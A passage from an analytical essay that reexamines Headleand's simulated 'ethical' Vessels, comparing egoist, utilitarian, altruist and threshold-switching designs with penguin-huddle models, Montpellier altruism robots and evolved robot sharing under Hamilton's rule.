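| Altruism Vessel | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

They beat the Hedonism Vessels by 1.5 with one resource, 1.5 with two and 2.4 with three. These differences are at least 2.2, 2.4 and 4.5 times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, though the evidence is weaker with one or two resources than with three.

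When there were several lamps, the Utilitarian Vessels spread out among them. If one approached a crowded lamp, either it or a Vessel already there would leave and usually come across another. The selfish designs often crowded around the lamp they had started near, which is probably why a third lamp helped them much less than it helped the Utilitarian Vessels.

With a single resource, the Vessels had no other to move to, and they took turns. At first they formed an inner circle and a deprived outer group, as the Hedonism Vessels had. As the outer group's welfare fell, Vessels from the inner circle drove outwards and the deprived ones took their places. This cycle continued throughout the run.

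Under this formula, collisions are probably a major cause of the cycle. Without a collision, a Vessel's welfare can fall only to −0.5, while it can rise to +1. A full Vessel beside the lamp with one full neighbour a patch away has a positive total of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. A dying Vessel two patches away that has not been hit contributes −0.3, so seven are needed to make the empathy value negative. If all of them have just been hit, the two full Vessels contribute only 0.9 and each dying one contributes −0.6, so two dying Vessels are enough. If the program followed the printed rule and Vessels left only at negative values, the outsiders reached the lamp largely by colliding with the Vessels around it. Some of the "concern" that moves a Vessel is then a response to its own pain from collisions, which is included in the average.

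A Utilitarian Vessel's own hunger is also part of the average, which could be another reason for the better survival counts. With no neighbours in range, the Vessel responds only to itself. In the dark, its own red light speeds it up once its charge drops below half, so it may find a lamp sooner. A Hedonism Vessel has no such response. One could test how much this matters by shrinking the empathy sensor's range until it detects only the Vessel's own light. If those Vessels survived about as well as the full Utilitarian design, little of that design's advantage would come from responding to others.

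### The comparison with penguins

Headleand compares the rotation around a single lamp to a huddle of emperor penguins. He writes that the birds rotate so that every member stays warm. The press used the comparison more loosely. In his BBC interview, it came just before his remarks about the panicked agents at the edge, which are Hedonism Vessels in the thesis. Geere, in *When you teach robots to be 'ethical', they turn into penguins*, applied it to how the agents clustered around a power source, which the egoists also did.

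Even the Vessels' rotation only loosely resembles the movement of penguins in a huddle. For *Coordinated Movements Prevent Jamming in an Emperor Penguin Huddle* (2011), which the thesis cites, Zitterbart, Wienecke and colleagues photographed a colony of about 2,000 birds every 1.3 seconds for four hours while the temperature fell from −33 to −43 °C. Every 30 to 60 seconds, the penguins took steps of 5 to 10 centimetres, which travelled through the huddle as a wave. Individual penguins generally kept their positions relative to their neighbours and did not force their way in or out. The huddle slowly turned over because birds tended to join at the back and leave at the front, but this was nothing like the Vessels' exchange of places between the centre and the edge. Zitterbart and colleagues liken one effect of the steps to tapping a bag of loose grains so that they settle. This seems closer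 to the Hedonism Vessels packing around a lamp than to the Utilitarian Vessels taking turns.

Agents can take turns without caring about one another. Waters, Blanchette and Kim (2012), in *Modeling Huddling Penguins*, built a mathematical model in which each penguin tries only to reduce its own heat loss. The program computes the wind and temperature around the huddle, finds the bird that is losing the most heat, and moves it to the most sheltered spot on the edge. It then repeats the calculation for the new shape. As birds leave the windward side, they expose those behind them, so every penguin eventually takes a turn in the wind. The time each bird waited between moves varied far less than if the program had picked birds at random, so the birds shared the burden almost equally. Waters and colleagues conclude that equal sharing does not require penguins to make sacrifices for the huddle,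 though they do not rule out that real penguins sometimes do.

Biologists have long argued over whether animals gather because they cooperate or because each one benefits. According to *A novel coupled fluid-behavior model for simulating dynamic huddle formation*, selfishness is the simpler evolutionary explanation, although a group whose members all act selfishly may gain nothing on average.

The Vessels' wiring is better evidence that they respond to the distress of others than the rotation is. A Vessel beside the lamp can move because of a neighbour's light, whereas a model penguin moves because it is cold itself.

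### The Altruism Vessel

To make an altruist, Headleand places the valence light above the empathy sensor with a shield between them, so the Vessel no longer detects its own welfare. He admits that a shield could not block all the light in practice, and suggests using coded infrared or radio signals instead.

The shielded Vessel is still somewhat utilitarian, since it may ignore a suffering neighbour if most of the others are contented. Headleand therefore adds a variable resistor to each colour channel, which weakens the channel's effect on the motors. With full resistance on blue and none on red, a setting he calls "charitable", the Vessel responds to pain and ignores pleasure. In the reverse setting, "elitist", it relaxes near contented neighbours and ignores distress. He suggests that Vessels with different settings might begin to show something like personalities.

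The elitist setting remained a thought experiment. In the worked example, an elitist Vessel would have an empathy value of 0.6 and stay. A hungry elitist Vessel might struggle to charge, because the blue lights of the Vessels around a lamp would slow it down before it got close enough.

All the Vessels in the altruism runs were charitable and left a lamp as soon as a Vessel with low welfare came near. When there were several lamps, they wandered from one to another. The altruists did worse than the egoists in every setting, by 2.3, 2.5 and 1.6 Vessels. Each difference is more than twice its largest possible standard error.

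Headleand had the Vessels draw their paths in a run with one resource, a lamp, to see how they died. Some of the dead had driven away from the lamp and were still facing away from it, while others had run out of charge on their way back. Such journeys were risky because a light sensor reaches only 5 patches, so a Vessel could detect the lamp from at most 12% of the floor. More lamps should shorten the search, and the number of surviving altruists rose by half when there were three lamps instead of one. The paths support Headleand's account of the deaths but do not prove it, because they do not show what each Vessel's empathy sensor registered when it left.

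Headleand told the BBC that some agents "were sacrificing themselves to save others". The traces are consistent with sacrifice but show little sign that it saved others. With one resource, about ten altruists died in an average run, compared with about eight egoists. A Vessel that took a vacated place could charge there only until the next sufferer arrived, and then it left too. Some Vessels may have lived longer because another gave way, but more died overall than in a population where none gave way.

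The altruists may also have kept one another moving. More movement causes more collisions, and each collision lowers a Vessel's welfare by 0.5. If a Vessel beside the lamp has a battery less than half full, a collision pushes its welfare below zero, and its red light then drives away its neighbours, which may collide with others. The treatment of dead Vessels could also matter. A real Vessel with an empty battery would have no light, but Headleand describes the simulated sensor as detecting all agents within range. If that included dead ones, a dead Vessel near the lamp would have kept driving altruists away for the rest of the run.

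### Two changes at once

Headleand attributes the altruists' poor survival simply to their ignoring themselves when working out the group's welfare. He concludes from the four designs that a community is more likely to survive if its members value their neighbours, but not at their own expense.

This explanation would be sound if the Utilitarian and Altruism Vessels differed only in whether they counted themselves, but the charitable setting also removed every contented neighbour from the average. These two choices can be combined in four ways, and Headleand ran only two of them. The table gives the empathy value each of the four combinations would produce in the worked case.

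| | Counts all neighbours | Counts only neighbours at or below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Counts itself | 0.34 (Utilitarian Vessel) | 0.31 (not simulated) |
| Leaves itself out | −0.23 (not simulated) | −0.5 (Altruism Vessel) |

In this case, the Vessel moves because it leaves itself out of the calculation, and ignoring the contented neighbour only strengthens the response. In a crowd, leaving itself out can be insufficient, and the Vessel then moves only if it also ignores its contented neighbours. Suppose a Vessel beside a lamp has four neighbours one patch away, each with a welfare of 0.8, and a single sufferer two patches away at −0.5. If it leaves itself out but counts everyone else, its empathy value is (4 × 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3)/3.8, or about 0.59, and it stays. If it counts only the sufferer, the value is −0.5 and it drives off.

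The four contented neighbours would also leave if the sufferer was within their range, because each would have the same empathy value of −0.5. Five Vessels would then give up their places for one that needed only a single place. This would waste a great deal of charging time, because the Vessels ignored their contented neighbours. Even a Vessel that counted its own welfare could leave with the others if it was low on charge.

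Running the shielded Vessel as Headleand first described it, leaving itself out and counting all its neighbours, would separate the effects of the two changes. Comparing its survival count with the Utilitarian Vessel's would show the effect of ignoring itself, and comparing it with the Altruism Vessel's would show the effect of ignoring contented neighbours. With one resource, a count near 4.9 would support Headleand's explanation, and a count near 11.5 would mean that the charitable setting caused most of the drop in survival. Running the other missing combination would show whether ignoring itself lowers survival more when the Vessel also ignores contented neighbours.

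Later work on simulated helping has used designs of this kind. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave one agent food that it could eat or pass to a partner. They separately varied whether the agent could observe its partner's energy and whether the partner's need added to the agent's own. Of the four resulting conditions, the agents learned to share only in the two where the needs were coupled. Yoshida and Man could therefore attribute the sharing to the coupling rather than to the extra information.

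Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built a smaller version by hand. The agent plans ahead, so it is not reactive, but it is simple enough that its parts can be switched off one at a time. It tries to keep its distress low, which is its own shortage of energy plus λ times its partner's shortage. In the simplest task, the agent starts with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent eats the food when λ is below about 0.91 and passes it on when λ is higher. Eating leaves the agent at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19, while passing leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44, so the agent ends with 0.25 less energy when it helps.

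Information about the partner made no difference without the coupling. Sanyal points out that this follows from the design, because the information can affect the agent's choices only through the coupling. In the Vessels, by contrast, a neighbour's light acts directly on the motors. Both later studies also kept the agent's own need at full weight in every condition (Yoshida and Man gave the partner's need a weight of 0.5), so their results don't show what happens when an agent gives its own need no weight.

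Of Sanyal's controls, the most useful one to apply to the Vessels left the coupling in place but fed it an incorrect value for the partner's energy. The agent stopped helping, so its behaviour depended on the partner's actual state and not just on having an extra signal. A similar test for the Utilitarian Vessels would replace the welfare of each neighbour with that of a randomly chosen Vessel elsewhere in the arena. They would still have bouts of restlessness, but these would no longer coincide with distress nearby. If they survived just as well, the benefit would come from keeping the crowd moving, as it may have done for the Hedonism Vessels. If fewer survived, that would be good evidence that responding to the right neighbours matters.

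## Switching between self-interest and giving way

The Altruism Vessels left the lamp whenever a neighbour was suffering, no matter how little charge they had themselves. To fix this, Headleand added a switch that made a Vessel selfish when its own welfare was low and let it give way the rest of the time. With a single resource, the switch raised the number of survivors from 4.9 to 14.1 out of 15, the best result of any design.

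### The value trigger

Headleand argues that few people are purely egoistic or altruistic, and that most vary their conduct with the situation. To make the Vessels do the same, he gave them a value system, by which he means a consistent set of ethical responses that allows exceptions and ranks the options when they conflict. His real-world example is a driverless car with two rules. It must avoid hitting pedestrians, and it must protect its passengers unless that would break the first rule. The Vessels also have two rules, which amount to this:

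1. Each Vessel has to keep itself alive.
2. It may not stop other Vessels from keeping themselves alive, unless giving way would break the first rule.

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, cited as another value system, have the opposite order, with a robot's survival last, after protecting and obeying people.

A circuit called the value trigger, connected to the wires of the valence light, makes a Vessel follow the two rules without storing them. While the Vessel's welfare is above a threshold, the empathy sensor stays on and the Vessel behaves like an Altruism Vessel. When welfare falls below the threshold, a relay turns the sensor off. In the standard version, the Value Vessel, the threshold is 0.

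Headleand says the Vessel then becomes an egoist, but going by the wiring, it becomes a Hedonism Vessel, because turning off the empathy sensor leaves the bump reflexes connected. This is a better fallback, since more hedonists than egoists survived in every setting.

The trigger responds to welfare, which also depends on position and collisions, so the charge a Vessel needs before it gives way varies. With the corrected welfare formula and a threshold of 0, the empathy sensor is on at these levels of charge:

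| Position | Nothing has hit the Vessel | Another Vessel has just hit it |
|---|---|---|
| in full-strength light | above 0% | above 50% |
| beyond charging range | above 50% | never |

A Vessel right beside the lamp should therefore give way with almost any charge, as long as nothing has hit it. In the thesis's account, however, a new arrival waits and charges until its welfare becomes positive. Collisions may explain the difference, because in a crowd they would keep a Vessel's welfare negative until its battery was more than half full. The printed formula would also explain it, since it requires a 50% charge beside the lamp even without a collision. But the Hedonism Vessels pictured with a welfare of 1 are still evidence against that formula.

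When a blocked Vessel rams the one in front, the collision term lowers the front Vessel's welfare by 0.5. As a side effect, this may turn off the sensor that would have made the front Vessel leave, and then only the bump reflex can move it.

### One Vessel through the cycle

Suppose again that light reaches full strength 1 patch from the lamp and that charging stops at 5 patches. A Value Vessel is in the dark with a 20% charge, so its welfare is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Its empathy sensor is off, and it looks for a lamp as a Hedonism Vessel would.

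The Vessel parks 2 patches from the lamp. Being this close adds 0.375 to its welfare, but later arrivals keep bumping into it, which subtracts 0.5. Its welfare is now −0.425, so it ignores the others and charges. At a charge of 62.5%, its welfare reaches 0 despite the collisions, and the empathy sensor comes on. Soon afterwards, at 70% charge, the Vessel comes within range of a neighbour in the dark whose welfare is −0.4. No other sufferer is nearby, so the empathy value is −0.4 and the Vessel drives off, leaving its place free for the neighbour.

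Once the Vessel is out of charging range and clear of the crowd, its welfare is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. It still responds to distress, but its battery is running down. At 50% charge, its welfare falls to 0 and the trigger turns the sensor off, so other Vessels' red lights can no longer push it past a lamp. Its own light has started to turn red, which can drive the charged Vessels away from the lamp.

The Altruism Vessel had no such final stage. If it returned to the lamp with 10% charge, the first sufferer it met could make it move away again. Headleand's picture of the Value Vessels with one resource shows eight charging in a ring around the lamp and seven that have recently moved away to let them in.

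### Survival with the switch

He also tested thresholds of −0.3 and +0.3, which he named the Egoist Bias Vessel and the Altruistic Bias Vessel. He ran each version 200 times per setting, as before. The table gives the survival counts for all seven types.

| Average survivors out of 15 | One resource | Two resources | Three resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism Vessel | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Hedonism Vessel | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
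| Utilitarian Vessel | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Altruism Vessel | 4.9 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| "Egoist Bias" (threshold −0.3) | 13.2 | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Value Vessel (threshold 0) | 14.1 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| "Altruistic Bias" (threshold +0.3) | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 |

As far as the thesis describes it, the Value Vessel differs from the Altruism Vessel only in having the trigger, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between the Altruism and Utilitarian Vessels. It also helps with the question that the other comparison left open. Almost all of the Value Vessels survive even though they still ignore their contented neighbours, so ignoring them is not fatal in itself, at least for a Vessel that stops giving way when its own welfare is low. This supports Headleand's view that the altruists died because they took no account of themselves.

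He concludes that having a switch matters much more than where the threshold lies. That is fair for survivors, since even the weakest of the three versions kept at least six more Vessels alive than the pure altruists did. The threshold looks more important when counting deaths. With three resources, an average of 0.2 Value Vessels died, compared with 1.6 at a threshold of +0.3.

A threshold of 0 may have worked best because an Altruism Vessel responds only to neighbours whose welfare is 0 or below. When the trigger's threshold is also 0, a Vessel either gives way to others or causes others to give way, but never both. At −0.3, Vessels with a welfare between −0.3 and 0 do both, so two needy Vessels can drive each other away from a lamp. At +0.3, those with a welfare between 0 and 0.3 do neither, and keep their places while others wait. Three thresholds are too few to confirm this explanation,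 but one could test it by moving both cut-offs together, for example to 0.2, and checking whether the advantage moved with them.

### Which version is more selfish?

The names of the two biased versions appear to be swapped. A Value Vessel gives way when its welfare is above the threshold, so lowering the threshold to −0.3 makes it give way more often, but Headleand calls that version egoist-biased.

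A Vessel gives way when its welfare exceeds the threshold, so a lower threshold makes it more altruistic. With a threshold of −1, it would give way for as long as it had any charge, like the Altruism Vessel. With a threshold of +1, its welfare could never exceed the threshold, so it would behave like the Hedonism Vessel. The "Egoist Bias" version has a lower threshold than the "Altruistic Bias" version and is therefore closer to pure altruism.

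If the thresholds are right and only the names are reversed, the more altruistic version did better in every setting, by 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 Vessels. Giving way slightly too readily would then lose fewer lives than holding on slightly too long. But the error could instead be in the signs. For instance, the program might add the bias to the Vessel's welfare before comparing the total with 0. A bias of −0.3 would then require a welfare above 0.3, and the more selfish version would have done better.

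The survival counts don't show which of these happened, because on either reading survival is highest at 0 and falls towards both extremes. The difference between the two biased versions is also small. It is less than twice its largest possible standard error in each setting, though about 2.4 times the corresponding error when the three settings are added together.

### When sharing can keep everyone alive

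Taking turns works only if the Vessels at the lamp gain charge at least as fast as the others lose it. Suppose N agents share n charging places. An agent in a place gains charge at a rate c, and an agent elsewhere loses it at a rate e. For the population's total charge not to fall,

nc ≥ (N − n)e

In the picture of the Value Vessels, n is 8 and N is 15, so the condition becomes 8c ≥ 7e, or c ≥ 0.875e. Charging can therefore be slightly slower than draining and still support everyone.

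This condition ignores travel time and the slower charging of Vessels farther from the lamp. If each of the eight places stood empty for a quarter of the time while Vessels changed over, on average six Vessels would be charging and nine draining, so c would have to be at least 1.5e. The condition also covers only the population's total charge, so one Vessel can still run out while waiting for its turn even when the total is ample.

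The thesis does not report c or e, but one lamp seems to have given enough light, since an average of 14.1 Value Vessels were still charged after 10,000 ticks with a single resource. Ten altruists and eight egoists died in an average run with one lamp. If the charging and draining rates were the same in all the experiments, they died because their behaviour left too much of the light unused or gave it to the same few Vessels throughout, not because the lamp was too weak.

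Sharing becomes harder if some agents never leave the lamp. If k agents stay permanently, only n − k places are left for the rest, and the condition becomes (n − k)c ≥ (N − n)e. One permanent occupant raises the required charging rate from 0.875e to e, and three raise it to 1.4e. Headleand gave all 15 Vessels in a run the same wiring, so his results don't show how the Value Vessels would fare among Vessels with different wiring. Simulations with the Sugarscape model do show how agents fare in societies that mix more and less greedy agents.

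### An earlier model of satisfaction and altruism

Simonin and Ferber, roboticists in Montpellier, had built a similar mechanism in 2000. *Modeling Self Satisfaction and Altruism to handle Action Selection and Reactive Cooperation* describes simulated robots that leave a base, search for mines and carry ore back. Each robot has a personal satisfaction, P, which runs from −1 to +1 and measures how well its current task is going. The robot also broadcasts a signal, I, over a limited distance. A falling signal repels neighbours that are in the way, and a rising one attracts neighbours that could help.

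A robot chooses what to do in three steps. Survival comes first, so a robot low on energy returns to the base to recharge. Otherwise the robot finds F, the strength of its best reason to carry on with its own work. This is P or the strength of the most pressing new task, whichever is larger. Finally, it compares F with the strongest signal it receives, and responds to the signal if

α|I| > (1 − α)F

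where α, the altruism factor, lies between 0 and 1. In the experiments α was 0.7. A robot loading ore at full speed has an F of 1 and responds only to signals stronger than 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If its task is going less well and F is 0.4, a signal of 0.18 is enough.

Both designs put survival first, but a Value Vessel gives way when it is doing well, while one of these robots is easiest to divert when its work is going badly. A Vessel's welfare value includes the battery, so a Vessel with a high value can usually leave safely. Personal satisfaction measures a robot's progress, so a robot that is making none loses little by stopping to help.

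In the main test, 100 robots worked five mines in a world where obstacles covered 18% of the area. They finished about 20% sooner than the same robots without signals, although Simonin and Ferber note that the gain depends heavily on the number of robots, the range of the signals and other settings. Part of the gain comes from robots calling others to a good mine, which requires little or no sacrifice from the caller.

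A second experiment focused on getting out of the way. In *An Architecture for Reactive Cooperation of Mobile Distributed Robots*, Simonin, Liégeois and Rongier (2000) put robots in a long, narrow space and measured how long the first one took to reach a mine at the far end. In 500 simulations for each type of robot, those that moved at random took an average of 226 steps. Robots that slid around obstacles were 5.9% faster, and robots that could also adopt another's request as their goal were 13.6% faster. They say, without giving figures, that changing the altruism factor had little effect on the group's performance, much as Headleand found with his thresholds.

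The method also worked on real robots. In *Implementation and Evaluation of a Satisfaction/Altruism Based Architecture for Multi-Robot Systems*, Lucidarme, Simonin and Liégeois (2005) placed two robots in a closed corridor where they could not pass each other. When they met, both stopped and their satisfaction fell. The first robot whose satisfaction became negative sent a repelling signal, and the other backed away. At the dead end, the retreating robot had walls around it and the other robot in front, so its satisfaction fell faster. Its signal became stronger than the first robot's, and the first robot had to retreat.

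The rule that Lucidarme and colleagues used compares the two robots, so the less dissatisfied one gives way even when both are doing badly. The value trigger instead compares a Vessel with a fixed threshold. If two Value Vessels with negative welfare meet, neither responds to the other's distress, and only their bump reflexes can separate them.

These studies weaken Headleand's claim that his thesis is the first to apply the reactive approach to the simulation of ethics. Its reference list does not include the Montpellier work. Simonin and Ferber had already simulated agents that broadcast how they were doing, interrupted their own work to help one another and put survival first. They also defined an "empathy satisfaction", the average personal satisfaction of an agent's neighbours, which closely resembles the empathy value, but they did not include it in the rule that controlled the robots.

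One could object that the robots were not strictly reactive, since they compare each signal with an earlier one. That would not rescue the claim, because Brooks's robots also hold a little internal state and Headleand treats them as the model of the reactive approach. A better defence is that the Montpellier group wanted traffic to flow and took the word "altruism" from the study of animal behaviour. They did not try to imitate egoism or utilitarianism as ethical theories. So the narrower claim, that the Vessels were the first reactive models of named ethical theories, survives this comparison. The broad one does not, at least by the thesis's own standard, which is whether an observer could describe the behaviour as ethical. A robot that backs out of a corridor to let another through surely meets it. (The conference paper *Towards ethical robots* calls the Vessels only a "novel approach",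 which is easier to defend.)

### Switching compared with blending

Headleand thought that the Value Vessels still looked robotic because they changed abruptly from one behaviour to another. He suggested improving them with blending, in which an agent follows several tendencies at once, each with its own weight. His example is Boids, Craig Reynolds's simulation of flocking birds, in which each bird keeps its distance from the others, matches their direction and stays close to the group. As the weights change with the situation, the flock moves smoothly.

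Blending would probably make the Vessels look more natural, but it might not help them survive. Suppose the empathy sensor's effect increased gradually with the Vessel's welfare and had half its normal strength at a welfare of 0. A parked Vessel might then move only half as far as it needed to, losing some light without making room for the Vessel behind it. With a switch, the Vessel either keeps its place or gives it up completely.

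The survival table allows a rough comparison between the Value Vessel and the Utilitarian Vessel, which already blends its own welfare with that of its neighbours. The Utilitarian Vessel's survival counts were 2.6, 2.0 and 1.0 lower. But it also counts its contented neighbours, so blending may not explain the whole difference.

Switching can be unstable near the threshold. A Value Vessel with a welfare of 0.3 drops to −0.2 when another Vessel hits it and returns to 0.3 when the effect of the collision ends, so its empathy sensor may turn off and on repeatedly. The Montpellier robots partly avoid this because a robot that has started to help continues for as long as the signal keeps changing in the same direction. A Vessel could do something similar with two thresholds, for example by starting to give way when its welfare rises above 0.2 and stopping only when it falls below −0.2. It would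 then need to remember whether it was giving way, so it would no longer be strictly reactive.

The two methods can also work together. Simonin and Ferber's robots switch between goals, then blend the chosen goal with avoiding obstacles and moving out of others' way. In the corridor experiment, Simonin and colleagues found that robots that only switched goals were 13.6% faster than those that moved at random, while robots that also blended the repelling signals into their path were 17.5% faster. Blending therefore saved about nine steps out of 195. They do not report how much the times varied between runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

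Combining signals can also cause problems when a robot needs one neighbour to approach and another to leave. The two changes in its single signal can cancel out, so neither neighbour responds. Simonin and Ferber's simplest solution is to give the attracting signal priority, which amounts to switching again.

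## Altruism that is evolved or learned instead of wired by hand

Headleand chose every connection and threshold in the Vessels himself. He also sketched how selection could produce good wiring, but he did not simulate it. Other researchers have experimented with robots whose controllers evolve and with agents that learn from reward. Some of these robots and agents come to help one another, but when this happens depends heavily on what the experimenters counted as success.

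### Copying the wiring of well-behaved Vessels

In Headleand's sketch, the builder puts a variable resistor on every sensor, so the strength of each link can vary between Vessels. The wires plug into a breadboard, so the builder can cross, switch or remove them. Small errors in setting the resistors add further variety. After a while, the builder picks the Vessels that behave best and copies their wiring in the next ones. Headleand compares this to pragmatic ethics, the view that a society improves its moral norms by inquiry and keeps each norm until a better one replaces it. He expected some surprises, such as vengeful Vessels that turn on anyone who bumps into them.

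The outcome would depend on which Vessels the builder copies. If the builder copies the Vessels that give way, giving way will spread however much it harms them. If the builder copies whichever Vessels still have charge at the end of a run, giving way could become rarer. Suppose one Hedonism Vessel shares a lamp with 14 Value Vessels. It takes the places they vacate and never leaves in response to their distress, so it is likely to survive, and the next generation will contain more Vessels like it.

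### Hamilton's rule

Evolutionary biologists face the same puzzle, since natural selection should remove any trait that makes an animal help others at its own expense. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a solution in 1964. An altruistic trait spreads when

rb − c > 0

Here c is the fitness the altruist loses and b is the fitness the recipient gains, where fitness is roughly an individual's contribution to the next generation. Relatedness, r, measures how much more alike the two are genetically than two random members of the population. It is 1 for clones, 0.5 for full siblings and 0 for strangers. Genes for helping can therefore spread even though they harm the altruist, if enough of the benefit goes to others who carry copies of them.

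Hamilton's rule has a more general form in which r, b and c are statistics calculated from the population. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, this form applies to all natural selection, even without kinship, which is why people dispute how much it explains. A demanding test of the rule requires the experimenter to set the costs and benefits beforehand. They are very hard to measure in living animals but easy to set in a simulation.

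### Robots that keep or share their food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, evolved simulated versions of Alice, a real two-wheeled robot 4 centimetres tall. Eight robots and eight food items started in an arena 50 centimetres square, and the robots had to push the food to a white wall. Each robot had four infrared sensors for finding food and telling it apart from other robots, and two vision sensors for seeing the walls.

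A small neural network linked these six sensors to three outputs. Two outputs set the speeds of the wheels, as in a Braitenberg vehicle. The third determined whether the robot kept the food it delivered or shared it. A separate gene set each of the network's 33 connection weights. The network had no memory, so the robots were strictly reactive agents.

Each population had 200 groups of eight robots. A robot that kept an item scored c points. If it shared the item, it scored nothing and the other seven robots in its group split b points equally. After ten one-minute trials, a robot's chance of passing on its genes was proportional to its score. The program then added mutations and occasionally mixed the genes of two parents. This continued for 500 generations.

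Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness (r) by putting clones in the groups. r was then roughly the chance that a robot and a randomly chosen groupmate were clones of each other. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, that chance is 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75.

Suppose a kept item is worth 1 point and a shared one is worth 4, split equally among the other seven robots. In a group of seven clones and one outsider, a clone that shares loses 1 point, and its six copies gain 6 × 4/7, or about 3.4 points, between them. The outsider has no copies in the group, so averaged over all eight robots, sharing an item gives the sharer's copies (7 × 3.43 + 0)/8 = 3 points. This is rb, the relatedness of 0.75 times the benefit of 4. It is more than the 1 point that the sharer loses, so sharing should spread. In a group of two sets of three clones and one pair, r is about 0.25 and rb is about 1, so sharing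 and keeping should do equally well. Among unrelated robots rb is 0, so sharing should die out however large the benefit.

The experiment combined five levels of relatedness (r), from 0 to 1, with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), the lowest of which was 0.01. Each of the 25 combinations had 20 separate populations. The robots began with random genes and shared about half of their food. Sharing rose to a high level wherever r was greater than c/b and fell close to zero wherever r was smaller. Mutation kept sharing from reaching either extreme.

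In the four combinations where r equalled c/b, the average level of sharing did not differ significantly from its initial value of one half. Individual populations drifted up or down by chance, and the standardised variance between them was more than ten times as large as in the other combinations. This is good evidence that the threshold was in the right place, because the values of r were about 0.25 apart and the other combinations alone could have missed a small error.

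Hamilton's rule predicted when altruism would evolve even though the robots did not fit the assumptions behind simple derivations of the rule, which are that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. In two of the combinations, Waibel and colleagues introduced single mutations into 4,000 robots each, and over 40% of these mutations changed foraging performance by more than a quarter. Many also affected more than one trait. In one combination, 54 of the 140 mutations that significantly changed how much a robot shared also changed how well it foraged, so there was no separate "gene for altruism".

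One simplifying assumption did hold, because the experimenters made a shared item worth the same whatever the other robots did. In nature, the value of help often depends on who else is helping. The score rewarded a robot only for food it kept or received, never for helping. Sharing spread because the recipients often had the same genes as the robot that shared. The robots could not respond to one another's need, because they had no sensor for how well others were doing and a shared item went to the whole group.

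Sharing was also unusually easy for these robots because it took one output of the network. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* describes an earlier experiment with Alice robots that required more elaborate behaviour. A robot that pushed a small token to the wall earned one point for itself. Pushing a large token took at least two robots and earned a point for each of the ten members of the group. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* reports that unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while related ones pushed the large tokens together at the expense of their own scores.

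Perceiving another robot can reduce helping. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes simulations in which robots without memory evolved in pairs. Robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help often. Robots with unrelated partners helped less when they could detect the partner than when the researchers made it invisible, so they were using their sensors to avoid helping.

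Kin selection can occur without clones or a numerical score. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), neural networks evolved continuously in a simulated world, with no explicit fitness measure to maximise. Parents evolved to feed their infants in environments where the young had difficulty surviving alone, giving up exactly as much as the infants received. This depended on parents being able to recognise kin and on relatives staying near one another.

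### Evolved rules for stealing and sharing

Spronck and Berendsen (2009), in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, gave agents a wider choice of actions. The agents lived on a grid of 30 by 30 cells and lost 10 units of health each round. An agent could wander, forage for up to 20 units of food, steal 25 units of health from a neighbour or give a neighbour a quarter of its own health. Each agent had five to seven rules that linked a test to an action, such as "if the closest agent is under 10 rounds old and my health is below 20, steal". These rules evolved, and Spronck and Berendsen called them the agent's "moral sense".

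The simulation had no separate reward for good behaviour. An agent that reached the age of 18 rounds with at least 50 units of health could mate, and its child inherited a mixture of both parents' rules, with occasional mutations. Each run lasted 20,000 rounds. The table gives thefts and gifts as shares of adult agents' actions in the last 5,000 rounds, averaged over 20 surviving societies. Nearly all the other actions were foraging.

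| Version | Stealing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agents | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Weak children, parents feed them by instinct | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Weak children, no instinct, stealing impossible | – | 15.5% |
| Memory of how each agent behaved towards them | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Reputation from the balance of gifts and thefts | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| One gift earns a friendly reputation for life | 37.8% | 3.7% |
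| One theft earns a hostile reputation for life | 20.0% | 0.2% |

The basic agents stole almost as often as they foraged. Spronck and Berendsen point out that theft carried no punishment. A theft also brought in 25 units, while a successful search for food brought in at most 20.

To encourage altruism, Spronck and Berendsen made agents helpless for their first five rounds, so that children needed their parents' food. All 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. Adding an instinct to feed children (the table leaves this instinct out) saved the societies, but hardly any further sharing evolved, because the instinct already kept the children alive. They then removed both the instinct and the option to steal, and filled all 900 cells with agents at the start. Only 20 of 2,000 societies survived, and in those about 15% of actions were gifts, mainly from parents to children.

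This was the most altruistic result, but societies in which parents did not feed their children could not last, so every surviving society that was measured had to contain some sharing. The 15% figure shows that parental care can persist once enough agents have it, but 99% of societies died out, which suggests that it rarely became established in time.

Memory did not lead to sharing, probably because the agents lived for at most 100 rounds and moved around too much to meet the same neighbours often. Reputation avoids this problem because an agent can respond to the reputation of another agent it has never met. When a single theft marked an agent as hostile for life, others evolved to steal from hostile agents, many of which died before they could mate. Stealing fell by more than half, but agents still gave almost nothing away.

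Permanent friendly reputations led to some sharing, but the amount varied so much between societies that several probably had almost none. Spronck and Berendsen claim that stealing fell significantly in every version, but this is doubtful for this version, because the drop of 8 percentage points is only about 1.7 times its standard error. The results better support their more modest conclusion that ethical behaviour can evolve in a simple society under the right circumstances.

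### Learning from other people's reactions

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose a robot that would learn right and wrong during its own lifetime, whereas evolution adjusts behaviour over generations. They reject fixed rules such as Asimov's laws, which assume that a robot understands the rules and their consequences and always perceives the situation accurately. They would instead base the robot's values on its body. Internal variables that it has to regulate, together with simulated hormones, would make some events good or bad for the robot itself, and contact with people would extend these values to what happens to others.

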